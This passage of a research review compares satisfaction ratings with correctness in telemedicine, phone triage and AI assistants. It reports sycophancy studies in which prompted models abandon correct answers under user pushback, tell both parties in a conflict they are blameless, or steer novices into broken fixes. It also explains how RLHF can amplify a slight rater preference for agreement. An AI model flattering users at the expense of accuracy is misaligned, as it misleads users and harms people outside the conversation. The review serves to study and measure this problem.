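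*Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice* (Kambam, Salehian and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to comparing ratings with correctness. It uses 47,695 rated video visits to another American service, Included Health, in 2021 and 2022. The study included only patients diagnosed with bronchitis or an upper respiratory infection and excluded anyone with another condition that might justify an antibiotic, so every antibiotic in the sample was a mistake if the recorded diagnoses were right.

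| What the patient received | Five stars, Martinez and colleagues | Five stars, Kambam and colleagues | One star, Kambam and colleagues | Average stars, Kambam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prescription | 72% | 92.4% | 2.4% | 4.83 |
| Another medicine | 86% | 95.6% | 0.4% | 4.93 |
| An antibiotic | 90% | 97.7% | 0.1% | 4.97 |

(The averages in the last column follow from the published counts of each star rating.)

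The patients who received the wrong treatment gave the best ratings. Kambam and colleagues doubt whether the differences matter, because more than nine patients in ten gave five stars whatever treatment they received. They are right about satisfaction in general, but their argument understates the pressure on doctors. One-star ratings were about 17 times as common after visits without a prescription (265 of 10,967) as after visits with an antibiotic (10 of 7,074). Patients on the service that Martinez and colleagues studied could choose their doctor, and they often distinguished between 4.7 and 4.9 stars. If patients elsewhere make such fine distinctions, a doctor could lose work over a gap of 0.14 stars.

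Ratings also differed by diagnosis. Patients diagnosed with bronchitis had about 1.6 times the odds of giving five stars that patients with an upper respiratory infection had, even after adjustment for what they were prescribed. Kambam and colleagues suggest that patients felt vindicated by the more serious-sounding name. If this guess is right, a doctor could raise her ratings just by choosing the more serious-sounding of two plausible diagnoses.

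The service's doctors had taken a course on when to prescribe antibiotics, which used role play to teach them how to explain a refusal. They prescribed antibiotics for upper respiratory infections almost 75% less often than published rates for telemedicine, and about half as often for bronchitis, yet their ratings were higher than in earlier studies. The patients, period and diagnoses all differed, so this isn't an experiment. But *Implementation of an Antibiotic Stewardship Initiative in a Large Urgent Care Network* reports a similar result at a network that set out to reduce antibiotic use, where average satisfaction among patients with respiratory conditions went from 4.4 to 4.3.

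Explaining takes time, however. At Included Health, each extra minute of conversation raised the odds of a five-star rating by about 3%, while an antibiotic prescription multiplied them by about 2.6. On those estimates, a doctor would have to talk for another half an hour to raise the odds as much as an antibiotic does. That figure is an extrapolation, since the average visit lasted nine minutes and hardly any can have lasted half an hour. Prescribing another medicine, such as a cough suppressant or nasal spray, raised the odds about as much as 15 extra minutes of conversation would. So the easy way for a doctor to get good ratings without misusing antibiotics is to prescribe something harmless.

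WHYY reports that Martinez's team proposed leaving visits for respiratory infections out of doctors' overall ratings. That would remove the incentive where the evidence for it is strongest. But patients also want painkillers, scans and sick notes, and a service can't exclude every visit in which the doctor might need to refuse a request.

### Test calls to out-of-hours centres

Telephone triage means deciding over the phone how urgently a patient needs care and what kind. Derkx, Rethans and colleagues (2008), in *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling*, tested it in the Netherlands, where people ring a regional centre when their own doctor's surgery is closed. Trained callers posed as patients or parents and presented each of seven cases three times to each of 17 centres, for a total of 357 calls. None of the centres detected a test call.

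The cases included three pairs in which the two versions differed in one detail. In one pair, a parent called about a five-year-old boy who had vomited and asked whether to give him paracetamol. In the first version, the boy could safely stay at home. In the second, he had hit his head that afternoon and needed to see a doctor that evening, but the parent mentioned the fall only if the triagist (the person handling the call) asked about it. The other pairs concerned an adult with a nosebleed, who in one version also had unexplained bruises, and an adult with a fever, who in one version had been taking antimalarial drugs irregularly.

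Triagists chose the right level of urgency in 58% of calls. This figure overstates their skill, because four of the seven cases called for self-care, and advising every caller to stay at home would have scored 57%. Triagists were right in 94 to 100% of calls where the patient could stay at home. When the patient needed to be seen that evening, they were right in 2% of calls about the head injury, 2% about the bruises and 22% about the antimalarial drugs.

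Derkx and colleagues' test is harsh because it left out cases that needed immediate care, and earlier research they cite found that triagists handled the most urgent calls very accurately. Triage appears much safer in ordinary use. *Development and testing of the KERNset*, which describes a tool for scoring these calls, reports that about 10% of contacts are potentially unsafe on average, compared with 50% in tests with high-risk simulated patients. As with library desks and tax lines, the choice of questions accounts for much of the difference.

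The triagists failed mostly because they didn't ask the necessary questions. A panel of doctors had listed between 9 and 15 obligatory questions for each case, and on average triagists asked 21% of them. A parent who hears a calm voice recommend rest and paracetamol can't know that the triagist should have asked about a fall. She might give the call five stars, and that rating would accurately reflect everything she could observe.

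Triagists at one centre asked 42% of the obligatory questions, twice the average, but still reached the right decision in only 52% of calls. Some triagists heard the crucial detail and misjudged it. One gave a caller with a nosebleed and bruises an attentive reply and a plausible explanation, that there might be something wrong with his blood, but wrongly advised him to see his doctor the following week.

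Derkx's team also scored the triagists' communication in all the calls, as Derkx confirmed in a published reply to comments on *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling*. *Quality of communication during telephone triage at Dutch out-of-hours centres* (2009) gives an average score of 35% of the maximum. Triagists usually phrased their medical questions properly, but they asked little about the caller's circumstances or expectations and seldom checked that the caller had understood and accepted the advice.

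In the Netherlands both accuracy and communication were poor, unlike on the American tax line, where nearly every agent was professional. Communication was strongly correlated with call length (0.86). Similarly, in the Illinois library study, librarians who spent more time with a student scored better for manner. A centre that pushes staff to keep calls short will probably get worse communication.

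These averages can't show whether the better communicators were also more accurate, but other studies suggest that they are. *Factors affecting communication during telephone triage in medical call centres* (Fotland, Midtbø and colleagues, 2024) cites two studies that found more accurate decisions in calls with better communication, and evidence that callers who are satisfied with the conversation are more likely to follow the advice. Good communication in these studies includes finding out why the person rang and checking what she has understood, not just being pleasant. These steps are much like the follow-up questions that made Maryland's librarians more accurate.

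*Development and testing of the KERNset* reports that about 47% of patients who receive telephone advice from a Dutch triage nurse later contact a doctor or service again, and that those who had a better experience with the nurse are less likely to do so. These nurses may have given better advice, or they may have been more reassuring, in which case some patients who should have called back will have stayed at home. A company that assumes a customer's problem is solved when they don't call back faces the same ambiguity, but here a wrong assumption could leave a child with an untreated head injury.

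### Why hospital studies look more favourable

Other research links good patient experiences with good care. Doyle, Lennox and Bell (2013) reviewed 55 studies in *A systematic review of evidence on the links between patient experience and clinical safety and effectiveness*. *Validation of the person-centred coordinated care experience questionnaire (P3CEQ)* describes the established finding as a consistent, positive association between patients' experiences and measures of safety and effectiveness, across many diseases, settings and types of study. This evidence is much broader than Chang and colleagues' study of 236 elderly Americans, so citing only that study omits most of the research.

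Part of the disagreement comes from what researchers ask. *Let Us Take It into Our Own Hands* distinguishes between patient experience, which is what happened from the patient's point of view, and satisfaction, which is likely to reflect what the patient expected. "Did someone explain what the tablets were for?" asks about experience, while "How would you rate your care?" asks for a general impression. A patient can answer the first question fairly accurately without knowing any medicine, and the answer bears on whether she will take the tablets properly.

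Data from 233 American Medicare health plans in 1998 fit this explanation. Plans whose members more often reported getting the care they needed tended to do better on most of the clinical measures. Members' overall ratings of their care were less consistently related to those measures.

*Patient-reported experience and quality of care for people with schizophrenia* compared an audit of care at about 60 British health trusts with patients' own reports. The audit results correlated at 0.33 with patients' reports of how their mental health had turned out and at 0.21 with their satisfaction. The correlation with satisfaction could be due to chance, and with so few trusts, the difference between the two correlations could easily be chance as well. But the difference is in the direction we would expect, because patients know more about whether they feel better than about whether a trust follows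 the guidelines.

But specific questions don't always get reliable answers. In *Construction of a questionnaire measuring outpatients' opinion of quality*, Gasquet, Villeminot and colleagues (2004) developed a survey for French hospitals and gave it twice to 38 patients. Most questions got reasonably stable answers. One question, about whether the doctor had warned of side effects, was among the least reliable, and patients' two answers to it agreed only slightly better than chance (0.17 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement). The researchers kept it because of its clinical importance.

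Gasquet and colleagues also randomly assigned outpatients to fill in the survey either at the hospital straight after the consultation or at home. Those who did it at the hospital reported higher satisfaction. Patients at home may have felt freer to criticise, or had time to think of something the doctor had missed. Ratings collected at the end of a video call are probably also higher than they would be if patients gave them later.

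The apparent link between satisfaction and correct treatment also depends on whether researchers compare patients or hospitals. For example, a well-staffed hospital might treat 90% of its patients correctly and satisfy 90%, while both figures are 60% at an overstretched one. If wrongly treated patients within each hospital are just as satisfied as the rest, the ratings won't help a manager identify them. Yet comparing the two hospitals would suggest that satisfaction is an excellent guide to treatment. If each has 100 patients and a researcher pools them, 78% of correctly treated patients are satisfied, compared with 66% of wrongly treated ones.

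The pattern was similar at Illinois State University, where manner and accuracy were weakly correlated across single visits and much more strongly across librarians. Averaging evens out luck, but a correlation between averages can also reflect anything that makes a whole institution better, such as money, experienced staff or good management. Patient surveys may therefore help someone choose a hospital but be nearly useless for checking a single piece of advice. Helplines usually want to know which of their answers were wrong, so the studies of individual patients and calls are more relevant to them.

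Good communication may also improve treatment, in which case the association is partly causal. A quarter of the patients whom Birhanu and colleagues interviewed had not told the provider everything about their condition, and those who held back were less satisfied. Perhaps a cold manner discouraged them from talking. If so, the provider lost information needed for the diagnosis as well as a good rating. (It's also possible that people who are reluctant to talk about private matters are just harder to please.)

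Better communication helps most when the clinician knows what to do and needs the patient's history or cooperation. It helps least when the patient wants something they shouldn't have, such as an unnecessary antibiotic, which would still be the wrong treatment however well the clinician communicated.

### Written answers from chatbots

A written answer has no voice or eye contact, so its manner consists of wording, tone and length. Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, drew wide attention to how well chatbots do on manner. They took 195 medical questions that people had posted on a public Reddit forum, each with a reply from a verified doctor, and put them to ChatGPT in late 2022. Health professionals then compared the replies without being told which was which. They preferred the chatbot's replies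 in 78.6% of evaluations and rated them higher for both quality and empathy.

Health professionals rated the answers, rather than the people who had asked the questions. Professionals are better placed than patients to spot a mistake, which makes the result more impressive in one way. But they judged the quality of the information overall, and the study didn't score accuracy separately. The chatbot's replies were also about four times as long, averaging 211 words against 52. Doctors answering strangers in their spare time tend to be brief, so the comparison doesn't tell us much about what patients hear in a consultation. ChatGPT has also changed a great deal since 2022.

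Shekar and colleagues tested whether readers could notice poor medical answers from AI. Their study appeared in NEJM AI in 2025 after an earlier version, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024). Participants without medical training rated answers from doctors and from an AI model on whether they were valid, trustworthy, complete and satisfactory, among other things. The researchers already knew which of the AI answers were accurate.

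Readers couldn't reliably tell the AI's answers from the doctors'. The accurate AI answers scored significantly better than the doctors' on most of the measures. The inaccurate ones also scored slightly better on average, but not significantly. So as far as the study could tell, readers were at least as satisfied with inaccurate AI answers as with doctors' answers.

This is the closest medical evidence to the case of the warm but mistaken tax agent, but it doesn't show that accuracy made no difference to readers. Only the accurate answers clearly beat the doctors', so readers may have noticed some of the difference. The important comparison here is between accurate and inaccurate answers from the same AI, since these were presumably written in much the same style. Comparing either with the doctors' answers mixes the effect of accuracy with all the other differences between a chatbot's writing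 and a doctor's.

The volunteers also had nothing at stake. A person with chest pain might read the advice more carefully than a volunteer reading about someone else's, or might be too frightened to read carefully. The volunteers never found out what happened to anyone who followed the advice.

An accurate answer helps only if the user acts on it properly. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 people in Britain. Each participant read about an imaginary patient and had to decide what kind of care the patient needed and which conditions might be responsible. Some could consult one of three language models, and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home.

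When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and they did no better than the control group at this or at choosing the right kind of care. This was partly because people left out details the model needed, as the parents in the Dutch test calls did until somebody asked. A model that asks more questions might therefore help more. The trial used models from 2024, which are now old, so the size of the gap may have changed.

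Expert ratings of a chatbot's answers would not have revealed this failure, because the answers were good when the questions were complete. Users' ratings might not have revealed it either, since someone who leaves out an important symptom can still get a clear, sensible answer to the question she asked. A trial could check this by asking people to rate the conversation as soon as it ends, recording what they then decide to do, and counting the satisfied users who decided to stay at home when they needed a doctor.

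## User ratings of AI assistants

AI assistants are courteous to nearly everyone, so rudeness rarely explains a low rating. But they differ in how readily they agree with users, which is also part of manner. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users, flatter them or validate them at the expense of accuracy or useful criticism. A developer can increase or reduce it with a few lines of instructions that users never see. Researchers can therefore have people talk to advisers with the same knowledge but different manners, which would be very hard to do with tax agents.

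### One model with four sets of instructions

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, made four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. The accuracy-first version had instructions to judge claims on their merits, correct mistakes directly and hold its position unless the user gave it a real reason to change. The mildly agreeable version had to affirm what was reasonable in the user's view before gently raising any concern. The strongly agreeable version had to agree even when it had doubts, and never tell users they were wrong. The default version had no special instructions.

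Naveed and Fain first ran all four versions through published tests. They scored almost the same on 12,032 exam-style questions, so the instructions hadn't made any of them less knowledgeable. On another set of questions, a simulated user repeatedly challenged the model's answer and argued for a different, usually wrong one. The accuracy-first version was right at the end of 81.9% of these exchanges, and the strongly agreeable version at the end of 8.7%.

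Two hundred people in the United States then discussed three proposals with the AI: stronger content moderation on social media, a standard four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. Each person talked to the same version throughout, for about three and a half exchanges per topic. After each discussion, participants rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that they were satisfied, that they trusted the information and reasoning, and that the AI had treated their viewpoint respectfully.

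| Measure | Accuracy-first | Default | Mildly agreeable | Strongly agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions without pressure | 53.0% | 54.3% | 53.6% | 53.6% |
| Accuracy after the user pushed back | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| Satisfaction, relative to accuracy-first | 0 | +0.64 | +0.47 | +0.52 |
| Respect, relative to accuracy-first | 0 | +0.78 | +0.71 | +0.81 |

(The last two rows give points on the five-point scale, after adjustment for the topic and for participants' initial opinions, confidence and familiarity with it.)

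The accuracy-first version scored lower than the default on average satisfaction (3.76 against 4.41) and on trust (3.73 against 4.26). A developer who chose among these versions by satisfaction would therefore reject the one that best resisted pressure. The developer also could not use the ratings to identify the strongly agreeable version as a problem, because its scores did not differ significantly from the default's.

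That lack of difference is also evidence against the idea that users reward flattery without limit. Extra agreeableness did not raise satisfaction, and the strongly agreeable version's adjusted score was about 0.12 points below the default's. Naveed and Fain suggest that the default was already so agreeable that there was little to gain. In tests where a neutral model would match the user's stated view half the time, the default matched it 72% to 80% of the time. Its satisfaction score was also fairly close to the maximum.

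Naveed and Fain point out that their results do not show that people preferred incorrect answers. They measured accuracy on factual questions and satisfaction in discussions of policy, where there is often no right answer. The participants never saw a model abandon a correct answer, so they had no chance to object. This comparison is still better than comparing the Canadian tax line's accuracy with its satisfaction, because the same four sets of instructions produced both of their results.

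It's also unclear which part of the instructions people disliked. The accuracy-first version had to skip unnecessary praise and avoid softening its corrections too much, while the agreeable versions had to be warm. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of tone. Brevity may also have lowered the ratings, because the accuracy-first version had to stop once it had made its point, and in larger datasets people rate short answers lower.

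People might also have been less satisfied because the conversation unsettled them. Participants lost confidence in their opinion in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first version, compared with 3.6% for the default, though the overall difference among the four versions fell just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. Someone who learns that the case for banning plastics is weaker than they thought may have had a useful conversation without enjoying it. However, people changed their opinions at a similar rate with all four versions, in roughly 37% of discussions.

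In a separate study, Naveed and Fain asked 198 other people to write two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. Each person wrote a draft alone, got at least two rounds of feedback from one version of the assistant, and revised it. A language model then graded the drafts from 0 to 5 without being told which version had given the feedback. The average gain ranged from 0.24 points with the strongly agreeable version to 0.34 with the accuracy-first one, and the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly between versions.

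Sycophancy did no measurable harm on this task. But nearly two-thirds of the writers described their English as advanced, and most adults can write a complaint about headphones without much help. Praising a draft that is already good does the writer little harm. A fairer test would use a task that people can get badly wrong.

### When bad advice spoils the work

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) gave 24 undergraduates two programs to repair, one that predicts whether people have high incomes and one that predicts the quality of wine. The researchers had planted four errors in each program. The students knew the basics of machine learning but were not experts, and they had 10 to 15 minutes for each program.

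Every student used an agreeable chatbot for one program and a corrective chatbot for the other. Both ran on GPT-4.1 and received notes on which of the student's beliefs were mistaken. The agreeable one had instructions to go along with the student, while the corrective one had no extra instructions. For example, if a student thought the income model was too simple when it had actually fitted its training data too closely, the agreeable chatbot would tend to help fix a problem that didn't exist.

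Bo and colleagues scored each repair as a share of the possible improvement:

Improvement = (student's score − starting score) / (fully repaired score − starting score)

On average, students achieved 49% of the possible improvement with the corrective chatbot and 5% with the agreeable one. The 5% gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Results varied so much that some students must have made the program worse.

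Yet the students' ratings of the two chatbots for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment did not differ significantly. Half of the students noticed no difference between the chatbots, and another five noticed only things like formatting or tone. With 24 people, the study could easily have missed a modest difference in ratings, but it would probably have detected one as consistent as the difference in results.

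The students could see part of the outcome, because the program displayed its performance whenever they tested it. They rated their program as more improved after using the corrective chatbot, and they gave that chatbot more credit for suggesting alternative ideas. They rated eight things in all, so one of these differences could be due to chance. But they did not rate the corrective chatbot as significantly more helpful or reliable.

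One reason may be that many students, when interviewed, attributed any difference to themselves. One student thought the poor result with the agreeable chatbot came from asking it uninformed questions. For a rating to reflect bad advice, the user therefore has to trace the bad result to the advice as well as observe it. A customer whose internet is still down after a call will probably blame the agent, whereas a beginner stuck on a hard problem may well blame himself.

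A correct answer can lower a rating. In one case, a student was convinced that the income model had not fitted its training data too closely. The corrective chatbot rightly said that it had. The student ignored the advice and, still believing the chatbot was wrong, gave it a low score for reliability.

On average, though, students did not rate the corrective chatbot lower for disagreeing with them, whereas Naveed and Fain's accuracy-first version did lose ratings. The corrective chatbot had no instructions to be blunt, and in the researchers' example it praises the student's idea before correcting it. The accuracy-first version's low ratings are therefore more likely due to its tone than to its disagreement, although the tasks and participants differed too much to be sure. If tone is the reason, developers can build assistants that correct people without losing much approval.

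The conditions favoured a large gap in results. A separate model had read the solutions and told both chatbots where the student was going wrong, which an ordinary assistant would have to work out for itself. The researchers also encouraged students to offer their own theories. In trial runs, when people only asked what was wrong with the code, the two chatbots behaved much the same. Users who want to avoid sycophancy can therefore leave out their own theory, so that the model has no opinion to agree with.

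### Advice about personal conflicts

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied people who discussed a personal conflict with an AI. According to Naveed and Fain, sycophantic AI made participants more confident in their own position and less willing to repair the relationship. Naveed and Fain cite this work and a study of political conversations as evidence that people trust and prefer sycophantic answers even when those answers affect their judgment.

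Here ratings and outcomes moved in opposite directions, which is worse than what happened to Bo and colleagues' students. But it is less obvious that the outcome was bad, because there is no equivalent of a tax code for deciding who should apologise after a quarrel, and some people who become less willing to make up are right not to. Lower willingness to repair a relationship is worrying on average, but it doesn't show that any particular piece of advice was wrong.

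Naveed and Fain tested whether a model's verdicts were consistent, using 1,591 conflicts that people had described on a Reddit forum, each paired with a version told from the other side. When instructed to be strongly agreeable, the model assured both people that they were not in the wrong in 63% of the pairs, compared with 25% by default and 19% when instructed to put accuracy first. Sometimes both people really are blameless, but that can't explain why the rate more than tripled between the accuracy-first and strongly agreeable versions, since only the instructions changed.

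Both people would have reason to be pleased with the answer, and neither rating would reveal the contradiction. Ratings of such advice can also miss harm to people outside the conversation, which is mostly not a problem for tax lines. The person who suffers from the mistake may be a partner or flatmate who never gets an apology and doesn't get to rate the conversation.

### What people say they want and what they reward

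People say they want the truth from AI. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey by Coelho and Hale in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value. Such answers are easy to give, though, so researchers have compared them with how the same people rate real responses.

The ratings that Chen and colleagues analysed allow this comparison because participants first said how important factual answers and other qualities were to them. They then put their own questions to up to four models at once and rated each reply from 1 to 100. Chen and colleagues compared replies to the same question, rated by the same person, so a generous rater or an easy question could not distort the result.

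The study measured twelve features of each reply's text. Seven were meant to match qualities in the survey, and the other five, including length, covered things the survey didn't ask about. The table shows how much the rating changed with a one-standard-deviation increase in each feature, holding the other features and the model constant.

| Feature of the reply | Quality in the survey that it was meant to match | Change in rating |
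|---|---|---|
| Length | None | +5.56 |
| Similarity to the question | Helpful and relevant | +3.69 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | None | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | None | +1.93 |
| Few defects, such as text that breaks off | Well written and coherent | +1.58 |
| Phrases of caution | Safe | +0.05 |

The five features that the survey left out explained at least as much of the variation in ratings as the seven it covered. This does not prove that people claim to value substance but reward length and layout, because the text measures are crude. The measure of factuality, one of the crudest, counts numbers and capitalised words (other than the first word of a sentence) per 100 words, on the assumption that informative writing contains more names, dates and figures.

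This measure counts names and numbers without checking claims against a reliable source, so it can't show whether people rewarded true replies over false ones. In the tax example, the curt agent's correct answer, "Yes, declare it", scores zero because it contains no names or numbers. "Under Section 12 of the Inherited Property Act 1987, the gain is exempt" scores 46 per 100 because six of its thirteen words count as numbers or capitalised words, although the Act is invented and the advice is wrong.

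The twelve features also leave most of the variation in ratings unexplained. Which model wrote a reply and where it appeared on the screen accounted for 19.5% of the variation in ratings among replies to the same question, and adding all twelve features raised this to 25.6%. Correctness could account for some of the rest.

Chen and colleagues also scored each of the 21 models by how factual, creative, safe and so on it had seemed to other participants. People who gave a quality more importance in the survey did rate models higher if others saw those models as strong on that quality. The effect disappeared when the researchers paired each stated priority with the wrong quality. So people do seem to reward the qualities they say they want, as far as they can perceive them.

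That is reassuring about people's sincerity but less so about their ratings, because participants also perceived longer replies as more factual. Someone who sincerely wants facts may therefore end up rewarding length. Asking people for their reasons wouldn't reveal this, since the reasons participants gave closely followed their impressions of the reply and had little to do with its measured length or layout. The students who watched the warm or cold instructor were similarly unaware of what had influenced them.

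Still, in written comments, at least 24% of participants asked for longer or more detailed answers at some point, and at least 7% asked for shorter ones. Those who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings. The replies came from late-2023 models and had a median length of 57 words, so many were probably too short. Users may value an extra paragraph much less when a current assistant has already given them a full page.

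The penalty for refusals is also hard to interpret. Sometimes the model is correct to say that it doesn't know or to decline to help, and users then give a correct response a lower rating. The library users at Albany were mostly content when a librarian told them honestly that the information was unavailable. Chatbot users may be less forgiving, or many of these refusals may have been unnecessary.

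### Votes between two answers

Preference data is a record of which AI responses people rated higher or chose over others. Much of the public data comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask two models the same question and vote for the better answer. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) analysed 10,000 of the site's English conversations from the summer of 2024. They had an AI model judge which answer in each pair showed more of a given trait, such as friendliness or confidence, and compared its judgments with the votes.

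Their measure, called strength, combines how often a trait distinguishes the two answers with how consistently voters go along with it:

Strength = share of pairs that differ in the trait × (2 × share of those pairs where voters chose the answer with more of it − 1)

The answers differed in formatting in about 71% of pairs, and voters chose the more structured answer in about 62% of those. The strength of this preference is 0.71 × (2 × 0.62 − 1), or about 0.17. It would be zero if voters had ignored formatting, because they would have chosen the more structured answer half the time.

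| Most encouraged traits | Strength | Most discouraged traits | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| More structured formatting | 0.17 | More concise | −0.09 |
| More verbose | 0.16 | More avoidant tone | −0.07 |
| More factually correct | 0.11 | Admits limits or uncertainty more | −0.05 |
| More examples | 0.10 | Refuses to answer | −0.05 |
| More confident statements | 0.10 | Ends with a follow-up question | −0.03 |

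Voters evidently favoured correct answers to some extent. The measure doesn't show whether they cared more about formatting, even though its strength was 0.17 and that of correctness was 0.11. If answers differed in factual correctness in only 20% of pairs, a strength of 0.11 would mean that voters chose the more correct answer in about 78% of those pairs, a much more consistent preference than the 62% for formatting.

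The figure for correctness is also uncertain because an AI model judged which answer was more correct. To check its labels, two of the researchers labelled 101 pairs by hand. Where both sets of labels showed a difference, they agreed 95% of the time on which answer was more verbose but only 64% of the time on which was more factually correct. Such errors would normally make the link with votes look weaker than it is. But the AI also tended to judge longer, better formatted and more confident answers as more correct. If style partly swayed its judgments, some of the 0.11 reflects a preference for style.

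Findeis and colleagues tested for empathy, friendliness and agreement, but none of them is among the five most encouraged traits. This suggests that warmth was not the main reason voters on this site preferred an answer. However, strength understates the effect of rare traits, because it can never exceed the share of pairs in which the answers differ in a trait. For example, answers differed in offensiveness in 70 of the 10,000 pairs. Voters chose the more offensive answer in about 87% of those, perhaps because the alternative was a refusal, but the strength was only 0.005.

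The same limit applies to sycophancy, because a model can agree with a user's false claim only when the user has made one. If the two answers could differ in this way in only one conversation out of 100, the strength could not exceed 0.01, even if every voter chose the answer that agreed. A very small strength would therefore be poor evidence that users dislike or ignore agreement with their mistakes. It's better to study people who are likely to be wrong, as Bo and colleagues did by recruiting novices.

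In other datasets, these preferences vary with the rater and the topic. In one set of 10,000 conversations, experts, non-experts and an AI model all judged the same pairs of answers. The preference for verbosity had a strength of 0.30 to 0.32 among experts, 0.37 among non-experts and 0.38 for the AI. The difference is small, and even the experts clearly favoured longer answers, but it is consistent with library desks and tax lines, where experts also seemed to pay more attention to substance. In the dataset that Chen and colleagues used, where conversations often concerned values or controversial topics, people again favoured long, confident and correct answers but also preferred polite and less casual language.

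The preference for confident statements resembles an earlier finding by Hosking and colleagues (2024). According to Chen and colleagues' summary, that work showed that people judge assertive answers to be more factual than they are. The models it tested are now several generations old, but the votes from 2024 also favoured confidence and slightly penalised answers that admitted uncertainty. A model that correctly expresses uncertainty may therefore lose votes to one that expresses unjustified confidence.

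### Style control on leaderboards

Chatbot Arena turns its votes into a public ranking of models, and developers advertise a high place on it. Long, well-formatted answers win votes, so a model can climb the ranking without getting better at anything else. In August 2024 the site's operators published a correction called style control, and in April 2025 they introduced a similar one for sentiment, such as how positive an answer sounds. Findeis and colleagues describe both corrections as responses to weaknesses that had appeared in the voting.

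Style control works by estimating the effect of style and the strength of each model together, in outline like this:

Log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + w × (style of A − style of B)

The log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio of A's chance of winning to B's. Style covers measurable things such as length and formatting, and w is the weight that voters give them. The operators can estimate w because the difference in style varies between contests. Suppose that A beats B 60% of the time, which is a log-odds of 0.41, and that A's answers are always longer. If the estimate from all the votes is that this much extra length adds 0.30, A's other merits account for only the remaining 0.11. With answers of equal length, A would win about 53% of the time.

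An episode from April 2025 shows why such a correction matters. Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download at about the same time as a different, experimental version competed on Chatbot Arena. Findeis and colleagues gave the public model the same questions as the experimental one and compared the answers. The experimental version was more verbose in at least 97% of pairs. It also used more bold and italics, sounded more enthusiastic and engaged more with the user, but it was slightly worse at following the requested format. People who chose the public model because of the experimental version's ranking would have got a model that answered quite differently.

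Style control removes one distortion from the votes, but they still don't measure correctness, because they also reflect agreement, humour and anything else voters like that the operators haven't measured. The adjustment can also remove too much. A longer answer may win because it contains a correct warning that the shorter one lacks, and the adjustment will then attribute part of that win to length.

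If a voter compares two answers that contradict each other, they know that at least one must be wrong, like the Canadian taxpayers who rang again and got different advice. Someone who presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down in an ordinary chatbot usually sees only one answer, so they can miss an error more easily, and a pleasant manner probably counts for more. This matters most when developers use these ratings in training, as OpenAI did before it withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 for being too sycophantic.

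## Training AI models on user ratings

Training on user ratings can change an AI assistant in days, while a bonus for high ratings might take a few months to change how a tax agent talks to callers. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe training runs at Meta that took a day or two and consisted of about 10,000 rounds with 128 prompts each. Every round made the assistant slightly more likely to write the kind of answer that gets a good rating. If users even slightly prefer something other than a correct answer, training can exaggerate that preference.

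### From ratings to behaviour

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps:

1. People judge the assistant's answers. They either choose between two answers to the same question or give a single answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.
2. The developer trains a reward model on these judgments. This is a separate AI model that reads a question and an answer and returns a number, which should be higher the more people would like the answer.
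3. The assistant writes new answers, and the reward model scores them. The developer's software then adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely.

In the third step, a reward model rates the answers because there are too many for people to rate. Meta's assistant, for example, generated four answers to each prompt, or roughly five million in a training run.

For choices between two answers, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It turns two scores into a probability:

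P(people choose A over B) = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

Suppose 100 raters who don't know the tax code compare two answers to the woman who asked whether she must declare the gain on her father's flat, and 70 choose a warm, wrong answer over a curt, right one. Training moves the two scores apart until the formula gives 70%, which takes a gap of 0.85. If the warm answer scores 0.85 and the curt one 0, the formula gives 2.34 / (2.34 + 1), or 0.70. Only the gap matters, so scores of 10.85 and 10 would give the same result.

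The reward model must also score answers that nobody has rated, so it relies on features that correlated with approval in rated answers. If raters tended to approve of condolences and a confident tone, it may also give high scores to answers about other taxes that have these features.

Users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to one answer at a time, so the reward model predicts the chance of a thumbs-up rather than which of two answers people prefer. Han and colleagues tested how much this matters by keeping one answer from each pair in a public set of comparisons and labelling it good or bad. A reward model trained on these single labels was only about 3% less accurate than one trained on the full comparisons at predicting which of two answers people preferred. But the original raters had seen both answers before choosing, so the test couldn't measure what is lost when people see only one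 answer.

### How a small bias grows

In step 3, developers usually add a penalty that stops the assistant from drifting too far from its original behaviour. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, give the standard version, in which training maximises the average of

reward − β × log(new probability of the answer / original probability of the answer)

where β sets the size of the penalty. The best solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(reward/β) and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With a small β, even a small difference in reward therefore has a large effect.

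Suppose an assistant agrees with a user's mistake 10% of the time and corrects it 90% of the time. Raters choose the agreeable answer 55% of the time, which is hardly a preference at all and gives it an advantage of 0.2 on the Bradley–Terry scale. The table shows how often the assistant would agree with the mistake after training, with and without a separate reward of 0.3 for a correct answer. (The numbers are an illustration and don't come from a real assistant.)

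| Penalty for drifting (β) | Trained on ratings only | Ratings plus 0.3 for a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 9% |
| 0.1 | 45% | 4% |
| 0.05 | 86% | 1.5% |

When raters prefer agreement by 55 to 45, stronger training on their ratings alone produces an assistant that nearly always agrees. If the extra reward is added, stronger training makes the assistant more accurate, even though the raters and their preference are the same in both columns.

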